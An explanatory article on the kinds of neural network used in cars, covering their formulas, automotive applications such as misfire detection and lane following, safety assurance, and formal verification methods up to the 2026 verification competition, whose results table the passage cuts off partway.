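# Convolutional, feed-forward and recurrent neural networks in cars: uses, verification and safety properties

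## The three kinds of network and what safety assurance asks of them

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar parts. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which training fits to example data. Engineers use neural networks in cars to find pedestrians and lane markings in camera images, estimate quantities that no sensor measures, predict where other road users will go, and compute steering or braking commands. For about two decades, most of these networks were fully connected, convolutional or recurrent. The way a network's parts connect affects how it tends to fail and how much anyone can prove about it before a car drives with it.

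### Layers and their formulas

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and applies a simple function, the nonlinearity, to the sum. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5, for which the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give the sum 0.87. The usual nonlinearity is ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves 0.87 unchanged and turns any negative sum into zero. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, attributes ReLU's popularity to its simplicity and good performance.

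A layer is a set of units that work side by side. With all the weights in a matrix W and all the biases in a vector b, a fully connected layer computes

y = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs and y the list of outputs. W has one row for each unit and one column for each input, so every unit receives every input. A fully connected network is a stack of such layers, each one feeding the next.

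The nonlinearity is what makes stacking worthwhile. Two layers without it would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), and that is just one layer with different numbers. With ReLU in place even a tiny network can do something a single unit cannot. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with two inputs and three units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

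If the inputs are zeros and ones, y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. In general, if s = x₁ + x₂, the output is s when s is between 0 and 1, 2 − s when s is between 1 and 2, and 0 everywhere else. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear like this, and many proof methods rely on this property, though a large network can have an enormous number of pieces.

Fully connected layers become impractical for camera images. A layer that maps a grey image of 1000 × 1000 pixels to a grid of the same size needs 10¹² weights. Dive into Deep Learning, in *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, derives the convolutional layer by imposing two restrictions on this one. If a pattern is to produce the same response wherever it appears in the image, a weight may depend only on the offset between the input pixel and the output position, which leaves about four million weights. If each output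 may also depend only on a small neighbourhood, say 3 × 3 pixels, nine remain. These nine numbers form a filter K, and the layer computes

y(i, j) = ReLU(b + Σ K(p, q) · x(i + p, j + q))

where the sum runs over the offsets p and q from −1 to 1. The same K and the same b serve every position (i, j). Real layers apply many filters at once to several channels. A 3 × 3 layer that takes a colour image with three channels and produces 64 output grids has 9 · 3 · 64 + 64 = 1,792 parameters, whatever the resolution of the image.

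A convolutional layer is thus a fully connected layer with most of its weights set to zero and the rest repeated. For a signal of 8 samples and a layer of 8 units, W has 64 free entries. Sharing by offset cuts these to 15, and a window of three samples cuts them to 3. A proof method for fully connected layers therefore also applies to convolutional layers in principle, but size makes the proof difficult. Nine shared weights still produce a million outputs on the image above, and a proof has to account for each of them. Sharing also makes the layer translation equivariant, meaning that if the image shifts by some number of pixels, the output shifts by the same number, except near the borders.

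A recurrent network contains a cycle, so that some of its units depend on their own earlier outputs. It processes a sequence one time step at a time:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at time t, f is a nonlinearity, and hₜ is the hidden state, the numbers that the network keeps as its memory of earlier inputs. A further layer usually turns hₜ into the output. In the smallest possible example, the hidden state is a single number, with f = ReLU, W = 0.9, U = 1 and b = 0. If an input of 1 is followed by zeros, the hidden state is 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 ten steps later. With W = 1.1, it would instead grow to about 2.6 after ten steps. The current input is zero in both cases, so the hidden state depends entirely on earlier inputs.

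Unrolling a recurrent network over T time steps, with one copy of the layer for each step and the same weights in every copy, produces a network without a cycle. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes unrolling as a way to train recurrent networks. It also lets engineers use proof methods made for networks without cycles, but a proof about T steps does not cover step T + 1, and nobody knows in advance how many steps a drive will take.

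Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training corrects the network using an error signal that passes back through every time step. The signal is multiplied at each step and often shrinks almost to zero. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, counters this with a second store of numbers, the cell state, and three gates. Each gate is a small layer that computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the current input and the previous hidden state. These numbers multiply other numbers in the network one by one. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, so a value near 0 erases an entry and a value near 1 keeps it. The input gate controls how much newly computed information enters the cell state. The output gate controls how much of the cell state passes into the new hidden state, and so into the network's output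 at that step. Because the gates use smooth curves and multiply computed quantities by one another, an LSTM is not piecewise linear.

A feed-forward network is one without cycles, so convolutional networks are feed-forward too. Automotive texts often use "feed-forward" only for fully connected networks, which other texts call multilayer perceptrons. "Fully connected" is the clearer name. A single network can also combine these kinds. Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019) note in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* that the last layer of a convolutional network is usually fully connected.

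### The chain from sensor to steering

A driving function is normally a chain of components:

- Sensing delivers raw data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and other instruments.
- Perception turns the data into a description of the surroundings, such as the position and type of each object, and locates the car within them.
- Prediction estimates how the other road users will move over the next few seconds.
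- Planning chooses a route and then a path and speed for the stretch immediately ahead.
- Control computes the steering, throttle and brake commands that keep the car on the path.

Authors draw these divisions differently. Grigorescu and colleagues count perception and localisation as one component, split planning into route planning and short-term behaviour, and do not list prediction separately. The open-source driving system Baidu Apollo, by contrast, has a separate learned component for trajectory prediction. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) reports existing safety arguments for several components, including this one. Any component after sensing may be a neural network or conventional software, so a learned object detector can feed a classical path-planning algorithm.

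Some developers replace most of the chain with one network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands, an approach called end-to-end. The assessor then loses the intermediate results. In a modular system, she can compare the list of detected pedestrians with the pedestrians who were really there, but an end-to-end network need not contain such a list. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) advised against encouraging the end-to-end approach in the car industry's functional safety standard, because the standard presupposes a stable hierarchy of components, and any structure found inside an end-to-end network may change when the network is retrained on slightly different data.

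In either design, each output changes the next input. A steering command moves the car, so the camera records a different scene. The controller and the vehicle form a closed loop, in which a small error can die out or build up over many steps.

### Specification, evidence and argument

Safety assurance means showing, before a product goes into use, that it is acceptably safe for that use. For automated vehicles, *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as making a valid argument, at design time, that the vehicles will have reasonable residual risk in their intended operational design domain. That domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a driving function is designed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites ISO 34503:2023 as the standard for specifying it. Safety assurance requires a specification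 of what the component must do, evidence that the component does it across the whole domain, and an argument linking the evidence to the specification. The written argument and its evidence make up the safety case.

A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For a network that computes a braking command from two measured quantities, an engineer might require at least half of full braking whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 10 metres and the closing speed is over 5 metres per second. This requirement refers only to numbers that the network receives or produces. No one has written a comparable specification for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, since it would have to state which of all possible arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues discuss the suggestion that such functions may be inherently impossible to specify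 completely, and cite evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. The difficulty of specifying these functions is also a reason to use machine learning for them.

In practice a training set replaces the missing specification, but it is necessarily incomplete. Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications to compensate for some of what is missing. For example, pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, so a system can reject any detection that implies a taller one. A rule like this catches some false alarms but doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian.

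Evidence that a network meets a specification comes from testing or proof. A test runs the network on a chosen input and compares the output with the specification. A proof shows mathematically that the specification holds for every input in a stated set. The three-unit network above shows the difference. One claim is that its output stays between 0 and 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1. This claim passes tests at the four corner points, and its proof takes two lines: s lies between 0 and 2, and the output is s in the lower half of that range and 2 − s in the upper half, so it never goes below 0 or above 1. Another claim is that two equal inputs always give an output of 0. This claim also passes the tests at the corner points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it is false because the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of 1.

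It is impossible to test a network on every image it could receive. The number of possible grey images of 1000 × 1000 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 2.4 million digits. Testing can therefore only provide a statistical estimate of the error rate. If 10,000 independently drawn test images produce no error, the true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so this result still allows for up to about 32 misread frames per hour of driving. The calculation also assumes that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the road. Salay and colleagues warn that dangerous situations are often rare, so a data set can represent ordinary driving well and still contain few of the cases that matter most for safety.

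A recurrent network's output depends on its hidden state as well as the current image, so a single image is not a complete test case. The tester has to choose a whole sequence, and the specification has to define which earlier inputs are allowed.

Proof is possible because the weights normally stay fixed after development. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, point out that a network trained offline behaves deterministically, so it can be analysed before use, whereas one that keeps learning in operation needs checks at run time. But a proof covers only the property as written and the inputs as described. A correct proof about the braking rule above does not help if perception reports a gap of 40 metres when the true gap is 8. Testing the complete car can expose such an error, so proof and testing can seldom replace each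 other.

### Why the code tells an assessor little

Safety engineers traditionally also read the program. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, assumes that people create software by programming. The standard's methods include inspecting the source code and measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concludes that some requirements of this type cannot apply to machine-learned units.

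The three-unit network shows why. Changing the −2 in its last line to −1 makes the output 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the network computes "or" instead of "exactly one". The program that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU is identical in both cases. A single test input runs every line of it, so line coverage reaches 100 per cent for both networks and does not distinguish them. A reader can work out the effect of each weight by hand in this example, but not in a network with millions of weights.

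Salay and colleagues call the arrangement of layers a generic execution layer because training implements the function. They assessed which of the 34 techniques that the standard listed for individual software units still work for a learned component. Methods that treat the component as a closed box, such as tests at boundary values, still work unchanged. Code walk-throughs need to be adapted. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a set of weights. Studying one set of weights carefully may not help with the next version of the product, because training can produce very different weights for networks that behave much alike, even with the same training data.

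## What each network does in a car, and why it was chosen

Engineers chose among the three kinds of network mostly according to the input data. An engine controller works from a few measurements, a camera delivers millions of pixel values in every frame, and a crankshaft sensor produces a stream of readings that mean little without the earlier ones. Some choices were instead due to custom and convenience.

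### Engine maps, virtual sensors and small controllers

Engine control software has traditionally relied on look-up tables. A typical table gives the torque the engine produces for each combination of spark timing, valve timing and other settings, and engineers fill it in by running the engine on a test stand. With ten steps per setting, a table over three settings takes 1,000 measurements, and one over six takes a million. *Neural Networks in Automotive Applications* (Prokhorov, 2008) describes a method that needs fewer measurements: engineers measure a few well-chosen points and fit a model to estimate the rest. The model can be a fully connected network, which has 161 parameters if it has six inputs, one layer of 20 units and one output. Convolution would not help, because the settings have no spatial arrangement like that of pixels in an image. Prokhorov also names several other kinds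 of model that can fit the same points.

A virtual sensor uses signals the car already measures to estimate a quantity it doesn't measure. For example, a model can estimate transmission oil temperature from air temperature, the selected gear and engine speed. Other networks estimate nitrogen oxide emissions or the flow of air into the engine. A virtual sensor is usually needed because the real instrument is missing or too expensive. *Deep Learning in the Automotive Industry* (Singh and Arat, 2019), an overview from the tyre maker Goodyear, gives the example of sideslip, the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves. An optical sensor for sideslip can cost more than $30,000.

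Batteries pose a similar problem, since no instrument measures their remaining charge directly. Prokhorov describes a network that predicts how the charge of a healthy hybrid-car battery changes over time. If the observed charge falls much faster than predicted, the battery is probably faulty.

Engineers have used recurrent networks for such jobs when earlier inputs matter. Some of the fuel injected into an engine wets the intake port and evaporates later, so the mixture in the cylinder depends partly on earlier injections. *Development and Real-Time Implementation of Recurrent Neural Networks for AFR Prediction* (2008) reports high accuracy for recurrent networks that predicted the air-fuel ratio of a test engine. Both sideslip estimators that Singh and Arat review are also recurrent. Engineers at Bosch and the Politecnico di Torino used eight LSTM layers of 40 to 100 units each, which took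 in accelerations, steering angles, wheel speeds and the car's rate of turn 500 times a second. A group from Porsche and the University of Stuttgart combined gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with an equation of motion, and used data from about 16 hours of driving. Their estimator's accuracy was 99.4 per cent on dry roads and 97.9 per cent on wet ones, but only 79 per cent on snow, where a driver is most likely to need stability control.

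Small controllers also have a long history. In *Neural Network Application to Diagnostics and Control of Vehicle Control Systems*, Marko (1990) presented networks for diagnosing powertrain faults and controlling an active suspension. *Intelligent Vehicle Systems*, by Gusikhin, Filev and Rychtyckyj, describes an Isuzu transmission controller that estimated the car's load and the driver's intentions with fuzzy logic, which applies if-then rules to graded quantities. A neural network then chose the gear. It was trained on a standard gear-shift map, recordings of uphill driving and an experienced driver's knowledge.

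### Objects, lanes and signs

A colour camera with 1280 × 720 pixels produces 2,764,800 values per frame. A fully connected layer of 1,000 units, each receiving every value, needs about 2.76 billion weights, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 needs the 1,792 parameters worked out earlier, or about 7 kilobytes.

Convolution saves mostly memory and training data, and much less arithmetic. Each of the 64 filters performs 27 multiplications at each of 921,600 positions, for a total of about 1.6 billion multiplications per frame, against 2.76 billion for the fully connected layer. Moving the filters two pixels at a time reduces the arithmetic further, because it leaves a quarter of the positions. Convolution needs less training data because it uses the same weights at every position. A training image with a pedestrian on the left also helps the network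 detect pedestrians on the right, whereas a fully connected layer needs examples of both.

In perception systems, a convolutional network that detects objects typically outputs, for many places in the image, a score for each type of object and the coordinates of a box around it. To find lane markings, a network can label every pixel, and to recognise traffic signs, it can assign one class to a cropped piece of the image. Grigorescu and colleagues contrast convolutional networks, which learn in training what features to look for, with earlier computer vision, in which engineers designed those features by hand, such as the directions of edges.

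The same method is also used for less obvious jobs, such as estimating tyre grip from camera images. Singh and Arat review three projects that did this. One sorted road surfaces into high and medium friction with about 90 per cent accuracy. Another, at Volvo Cars, used 5,260 images taken from YouTube videos and recognised dry, wet, slushy and snowy roads with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy. None of the three tested how vibration, poor light or bad weather affects the camera image, although grip estimates matter most in bad weather.

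In *Deep Learning in Automotive Software* (2017), Lami, Falcini and Mitidieri wrote that many carmakers and suppliers considered deep learning mature. Convolutional networks were of special interest for detecting objects, vehicles and road markings. The networks in actual applications could have up to ten layers and thousands of units, and their training sets ran from hundreds of thousands to millions of images. The authors credited Google's systems with a lower error rate than the human benchmark of 5 per cent, but that benchmark comes from labelling photographs, not driving. They also listed a built-in ability to adapt to a changing environment as a property of deep networks, but a network lacks this ability if its weights stay fixed after development. The only uses they gave for recurrent networks were speech and language, although Ford had been using them in engines for years.

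### Steering from camera images: ALVINN and PilotNet

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published ALVINN, the Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network, in 1989. It took 1,217 numbers as input: a camera image of 30 × 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 × 32 points and one further value. These inputs fed 29 fully connected units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the 46th indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The 46th output was also the further input value for the next image, so the network kept one number in memory between frames. ALVINN had about 36,700 parameters, including biases. After training on simulated road images, it steered a test van along a 400-metre path at half a metre per second.

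In 2016 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA published a network that the company later called PilotNet. It receives a colour image of 200 × 66 pixels (39,600 values) and outputs one steering value, the inverse of the turning radius. It has five convolutional layers, then three fully connected layers that lead to the output. NVIDIA trained it to match the recorded steering of human drivers, so nobody had to mark lane lines by hand.

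PilotNet has about 250,000 parameters but about 27 million connections, so each weight is used roughly a hundred times per frame on average. Nearly half of the parameters are in the first fully connected layer, which receives only 1,152 values because the convolutional layers have condensed the image. Connecting ALVINN's 29 units directly to PilotNet's input image would require 1.15 million weights, over four times as many as PilotNet has in total.

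NVIDIA's PilotNet showed that a convolutional network can learn to follow lanes and roads end to end. Singh and Arat cite this work and write that most autonomous vehicles use this approach, but their examples are research projects, which don't show that the industry has adopted it. Grigorescu and colleagues, in a survey from the same year as Singh and Arat's paper, treat modular and end-to-end systems as two established alternatives.

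### Engine misfires

A misfire is a failure of combustion in one cylinder. Misfires raise emissions and can melt the catalytic converter, and the law requires cars to detect them. Sensors that measure the regulated exhaust gases were unavailable or impractical, so engineers used the crankshaft's speed instead. A sensor times each tooth of a wheel on the shaft as it passes. Normal combustion speeds the shaft up slightly, and this increase is missing after a misfire.

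Prokhorov gives two reasons why the signal is hard to read. The driver and the road also make the engine speed up and slow down, and the crankshaft twists and springs back, which can make a normal firing look like a misfire or the reverse. A single reading is therefore weak evidence of whether a cylinder misfired. Engineers have tried fully connected networks on the problem, but he considers a recurrent network the best solution. Its inputs include engine speed, load and crankshaft acceleration, and it classifies every firing as normal or a misfire. It has to be quick, because a twelve-cylinder engine at 6,000 revolutions per minute has 600 firings every second.

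Prokhorov built a small example to show what memory adds. A network must tell a smooth wave from a sawtooth, and keep giving the right label after both signals drop to zero at 100 time steps and stay there. His network, with ten recurrent units, still did so when he extended the zeros by 200 steps beyond the training data. A fully connected network that sees only the last 50 readings cannot do this, whatever its weights, because 50 steps after the drop its input is all zeros for both signals.

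The recurrent network in the example reuses the same weights at every time step, so it has 131 parameters whether the signal lasts 100 steps or 400. Its ten units and one external input require 10 × 10 weights for the hidden state, 10 for the input and 10 biases, and the output adds 11 more parameters. A fully connected network with ten units and a window of 400 readings has 4,021 parameters.

Ford began working toward a production neural network in the 1990s. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 1998) announced that Ford had licensed the laboratory's neural network chip to diagnose misfires, after five years of cooperation. According to the announcement, an engine fires over a billion times in a car's life, and fewer than one in a million firings may be misclassified. Even that rate allows up to about a thousand errors per car. NASA Tech Briefs' *Compact Bit-Serial VLSI Neuroprocessor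 for Automotive Use* (1998) describes the prototype as a recurrent network.

The chip's best-known successor went into an Aston Martin, a brand that Ford then owned. Thomas (2004) calls the 2005 DB9 the first car with a neural network in its engine control module, in *Aston Martin DB9 is High-Tech Under the Hood*, an article for Ford's communications service. The car's twelve-cylinder engine fired too fast for conventional computing to meet the legal requirements for detecting misfires, so Ford added a separate chip that cost about $5. The engineers collected data by driving under many conditions and deliberately causing misfires. They kept back about 30 per cent of the data for testing, then tested the network again on data from a different vehicle. They considered false alarms more serious than missed misfires, since a false alarm can send a customer to the workshop unnecessarily. The warning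 light comes on only after a set number of detected misfires, so one wrong classification does no harm. According to Ford, the system met all misfire regulations worldwide.

Published accounts differ on when Ford introduced neural misfire detection and do not settle which type of network the DB9 used. In an interview with Agarwal (2017), in *Adopting AI in the Enterprise*, Ford's Dimitar Filev said that the company had introduced neural misfire detection in mass-produced cars about 15 years earlier, around 2002, and that it used recurrent networks for this in ten-cylinder engines. Thomas, however, describes the ten-cylinder engines as a follow-up to the DB9, so Filev's date is probably a little too early. The DB9's network was probably recurrent as well, given the prototype chip and Prokhorov's remark in 2008 that recurrent misfire detection was in production. But neither Thomas nor Gusikhin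 and colleagues, who worked at Ford and call the DB9 the most prominent use of a neural virtual sensor, state the type. Kirkham and Cambio (2006), in *Misfire Detection Including Confidence Indicators Using a Hardware Neural Network*, also do not state the type of network they used when they added a measure of confidence to each decision for an engine in series production.

Later work on misfires uses newer recurrent networks. *ML Based Misfire Prognostics using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) describes an LSTM that predicts which cars will later report misfire faults, so that the manufacturer can correct the engine calibration with a software update. A trial on a production vehicle line gave promising results from limited data.

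### Other road users and flickering detections

Trajectory prediction uses a sequence of past positions because a single position doesn't show where a cyclist is heading or how fast. Recurrent networks were an obvious choice because they process sequences. In a common design, one recurrent network reads the past positions one by one. A second starts from the resulting hidden state and predicts future positions one by one, using each prediction as its next input.

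Reusing weights doesn't necessarily make the network smaller here. An LSTM layer with 64 units and two inputs, the cyclist's coordinates, has 17,152 parameters, while a fully connected layer of 64 units that receives the last 20 positions at once has 2,624. The LSTM is smaller only for tracks of more than 133 positions. Its practical advantage is that the same weights work whether a cyclist has been visible for half a second or ten seconds.

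Prokhorov warns that any network trained to predict a slowly changing signal only one step ahead may learn to repeat the current value, which is nearly always close to the next one. Feeding the network's predictions back in for several steps exposes this fault.

Recurrence can also steady the output of a detector. Suppose that a convolutional network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 in most frames and sometimes drops to 0 for a single frame, and that the car reacts to scores above 0.5. A recurrent unit that computes

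hₜ = 0.8 hₜ₋₁ + 0.2 xₜ

from the score xₜ settles at 0.9 and falls only to 0.72 when the detector misses one frame. The price is a delay. When a pedestrian first appears, h takes four frames to pass 0.5, which is a tenth of a second later than the raw score at 30 frames per second. Conventional tracking software can do the same smoothing, so this job never depended on neural networks.

### Evidence and habit

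Of the reasons for choosing a network, the match between its structure and the data has the best support. The parameter counts for camera images are arithmetic, and the example with the two signals shows a task that a network with a short window cannot do. In misfire detection, a neural network allowed a car to go on sale, or at least to meet the rules. Prokhorov expected carmakers to accept neural networks mainly where alternatives did not exist or were much worse, and on Ford's account the twelve-cylinder engine was such a case. Elsewhere, business conservatism and existing software kept most neural networks in research in 2008.

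Convolution makes a small network possible, but the designer still has to keep it small, so low computation per frame is a weaker reason for choosing it than it seems. Singh and Arat list convolutional networks for image classification that range from 1.2 million parameters, in SqueezeNet, to 138 million, in VGG-16. SqueezeNet matches the accuracy of AlexNet, which has 62 million parameters, on a standard image recognition test. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in its fully connected layers, and Singh and Arat recommend replacing such layers with convolutions as one way to shrink a network.

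Mature tools reduced the number of labelled images needed for camera work. Training a convolutional network from scratch takes several thousand labelled images for each type of object, but developers can instead adapt one already trained on a large public collection of photographs. Singh and Arat consider the supply of such networks the main reason estimating grip from images looked more promising than other methods. The 5,260 images in the Volvo project would be very few without a pretrained network.

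Other choices look more like habit. Both sideslip projects found that their recurrent networks improved on classical estimators, but Singh and Arat knew of no study that had analysed how best to structure such a network. They call convolutional and recurrent networks the "natural choice" for automotive researchers because these had worked well in other fields. Lami and colleagues observe that engineers often start from algorithms that have worked on comparable problems, since they find it hard to understand what training has produced. This is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't show that the chosen kind of network is the best for the job.

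As of 2026, attention-based networks have taken over much of the research on trajectory prediction and compete with convolutional networks in camera perception. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) already covers vision-language-action models, which use attention throughout. The older kinds of network are probably least likely to be replaced in engine, battery and chassis functions, where the inputs are few and the computer has to be cheap. Carmakers rarely publish the architecture of the networks they sell, so outsiders can't count how many of each kind are on the road.

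## How a property of a network is proved

The three-unit network described earlier was small enough for a proof by hand. For larger networks, engineers use a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that a specification holds for every input in a given set or to find a counterexample, an input in that set that violates it. One basic method works for feed-forward networks, convolutional networks and unrolled recurrent networks.

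The following network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose y is a command that must never exceed 2.5. The network meets this specification because the true maximum of y is 2, reached for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. A verifier has to prove this without trying every input.

### Two cases for every ReLU

A ReLU is called active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing the state of every ReLU turns the whole network into a linear formula. The example has four combinations:

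| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive or zero | positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive or zero | negative or zero | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative or zero | positive or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative or zero | negative or zero | 0 | 0 |

Linear programming finds the largest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, and computers do it quickly. But each undecided ReLU doubles the possible number of cases. For a network with 300 undecided ReLUs, a verifier that works through every case would have to check up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

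A ReLU is undecided only if its input can be both positive and negative within the given set. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum in the example can be negative, so y is 2x₁ throughout and neither ReLU has to be split. Properties are therefore much easier to prove for small input sets than for large ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) measured the difference on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network is fully connected and has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one test point, proving that the advice stays the same took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

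### Why no fast general method is known

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether some allowed input breaks a network's specification is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method. They showed that a verifier that always answered quickly could also solve a well-known logic problem quickly.

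The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes 1 − c, and a small piece of network computes the clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. The ReLU keeps it at 1 even when two or three parts are true. A final unit adds the results for all n clauses, and the total is n only if every clause holds. The network's output can therefore reach n exactly when the formula can be true.

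One gap remains, because the inputs of a network can be fractions. With every input at 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in a formula that can never be true. The network needs extra units that rule out fractions. Katz and colleagues added two ReLUs per input for this purpose, but their condition, as printed, still admits 0.5. A condition that works is

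ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) = 0.5

because the left side is the distance between x and 0.5, and between 0 and 1 only the two end points are that far away. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in this part of the proof and in another, and repaired both. The conclusion stands.

They also showed that the problem remains just as hard for networks with one output and a single hidden layer (a layer between inputs and outputs). If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however, a verifier can try every combination of ReLU states and solve a linear program for each, and the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network.

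NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers train are often much easier to verify. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs settled all the others. For the properties they could decide, the deepest chains of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69.

### Interval and linear bounds

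Verifiers avoid most of the cases by computing guaranteed bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer from the inputs to the output. This method is called bound propagation, and its simplest form uses intervals. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does x₁ − x₂. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds on y are correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 2.5.

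The looseness comes from treating the two sums as unrelated. The first sum is 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second is 2 only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. Intervals lose this information. Linear bounds keep some of it by expressing each limit as a formula in the inputs. For any z between −2 and 2,

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1

The right side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2. Applying it to both sums gives

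y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Here x₂ cancels out, and the limit falls from 4 to 3.

Verifiers also need lower bounds, for instance when a later layer multiplies a ReLU's output by a negative weight. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU curve, so the verifier can choose the slope. In the example, a slope of 1 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only that y ≥ −2. A slope of 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. In a large network, the best slope for one unit depends on the slopes of all the others, so a good verifier searches for them together.

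A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Bound propagation is sound, apart from rounding errors, because the true output always lies within the computed limits. But it can leave a property undecided. If the computed upper limit on y is 3, for example, we have no proof that y stays below 2.5, and no input that makes y 2.5 or more.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. It splits again wherever the bounds still fail. This is branch and bound, and it settles the example in three cases rather than four:

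- If x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so y is at most 2. The verifier never needs to split on the second ReLU here.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero, the first ReLU passes its input on, and the linear bound for the second gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still be 3. The verifier splits again. If x₁ − x₂ is also positive or zero, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
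- If x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero but x₁ − x₂ is negative or zero, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

All three limits are below 2.5, so the proof is finished. In a large network, the method saves computation through cases like the first, where one tight bound removes the need to check every combination of the remaining ReLUs.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0 and at 0.5 produces three smaller problems, for which linear bounds limit y to about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, and this also proves the specification. Further splits would bring the limit closer to 2 without reaching it, whereas splitting on the ReLUs gives exactly 2. Splitting inputs works well for a network that takes five measurements but not for one that takes a million pixels. The verifier PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for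 large ones.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Branch and bound on ReLUs is complete because only linear formulas remain after the last split. Splitting never makes smooth functions, such as the gates of an LSTM, linear. It only narrows the gap between the straight lines that a verifier can use to enclose the curve.

Katz and colleagues' own program, also called Reluplex, combined splitting with linear programming differently. It temporarily allows ReLUs whose outputs don't match their inputs, repairs them one at a time, and splits only on a ReLU that it has had to repair five times. It solved each of eight simple questions about ACAS Xu within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial program for linear programming and related problems, solved three of them quickly but ran out of time after four hours on each of the other five. Judging by its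 logs, it seemed to fail whenever it had to split into cases.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest one, in which thirteen tools took part. Each task consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for an inconclusive result, and it lost 150 points for an incorrect result.

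The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks, covering aircraft advice, power grids, image classifiers and small transformers, among other things. On each benchmark the best tool received a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The table shows the five leading tools and nnenum, which came eleventh:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
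|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
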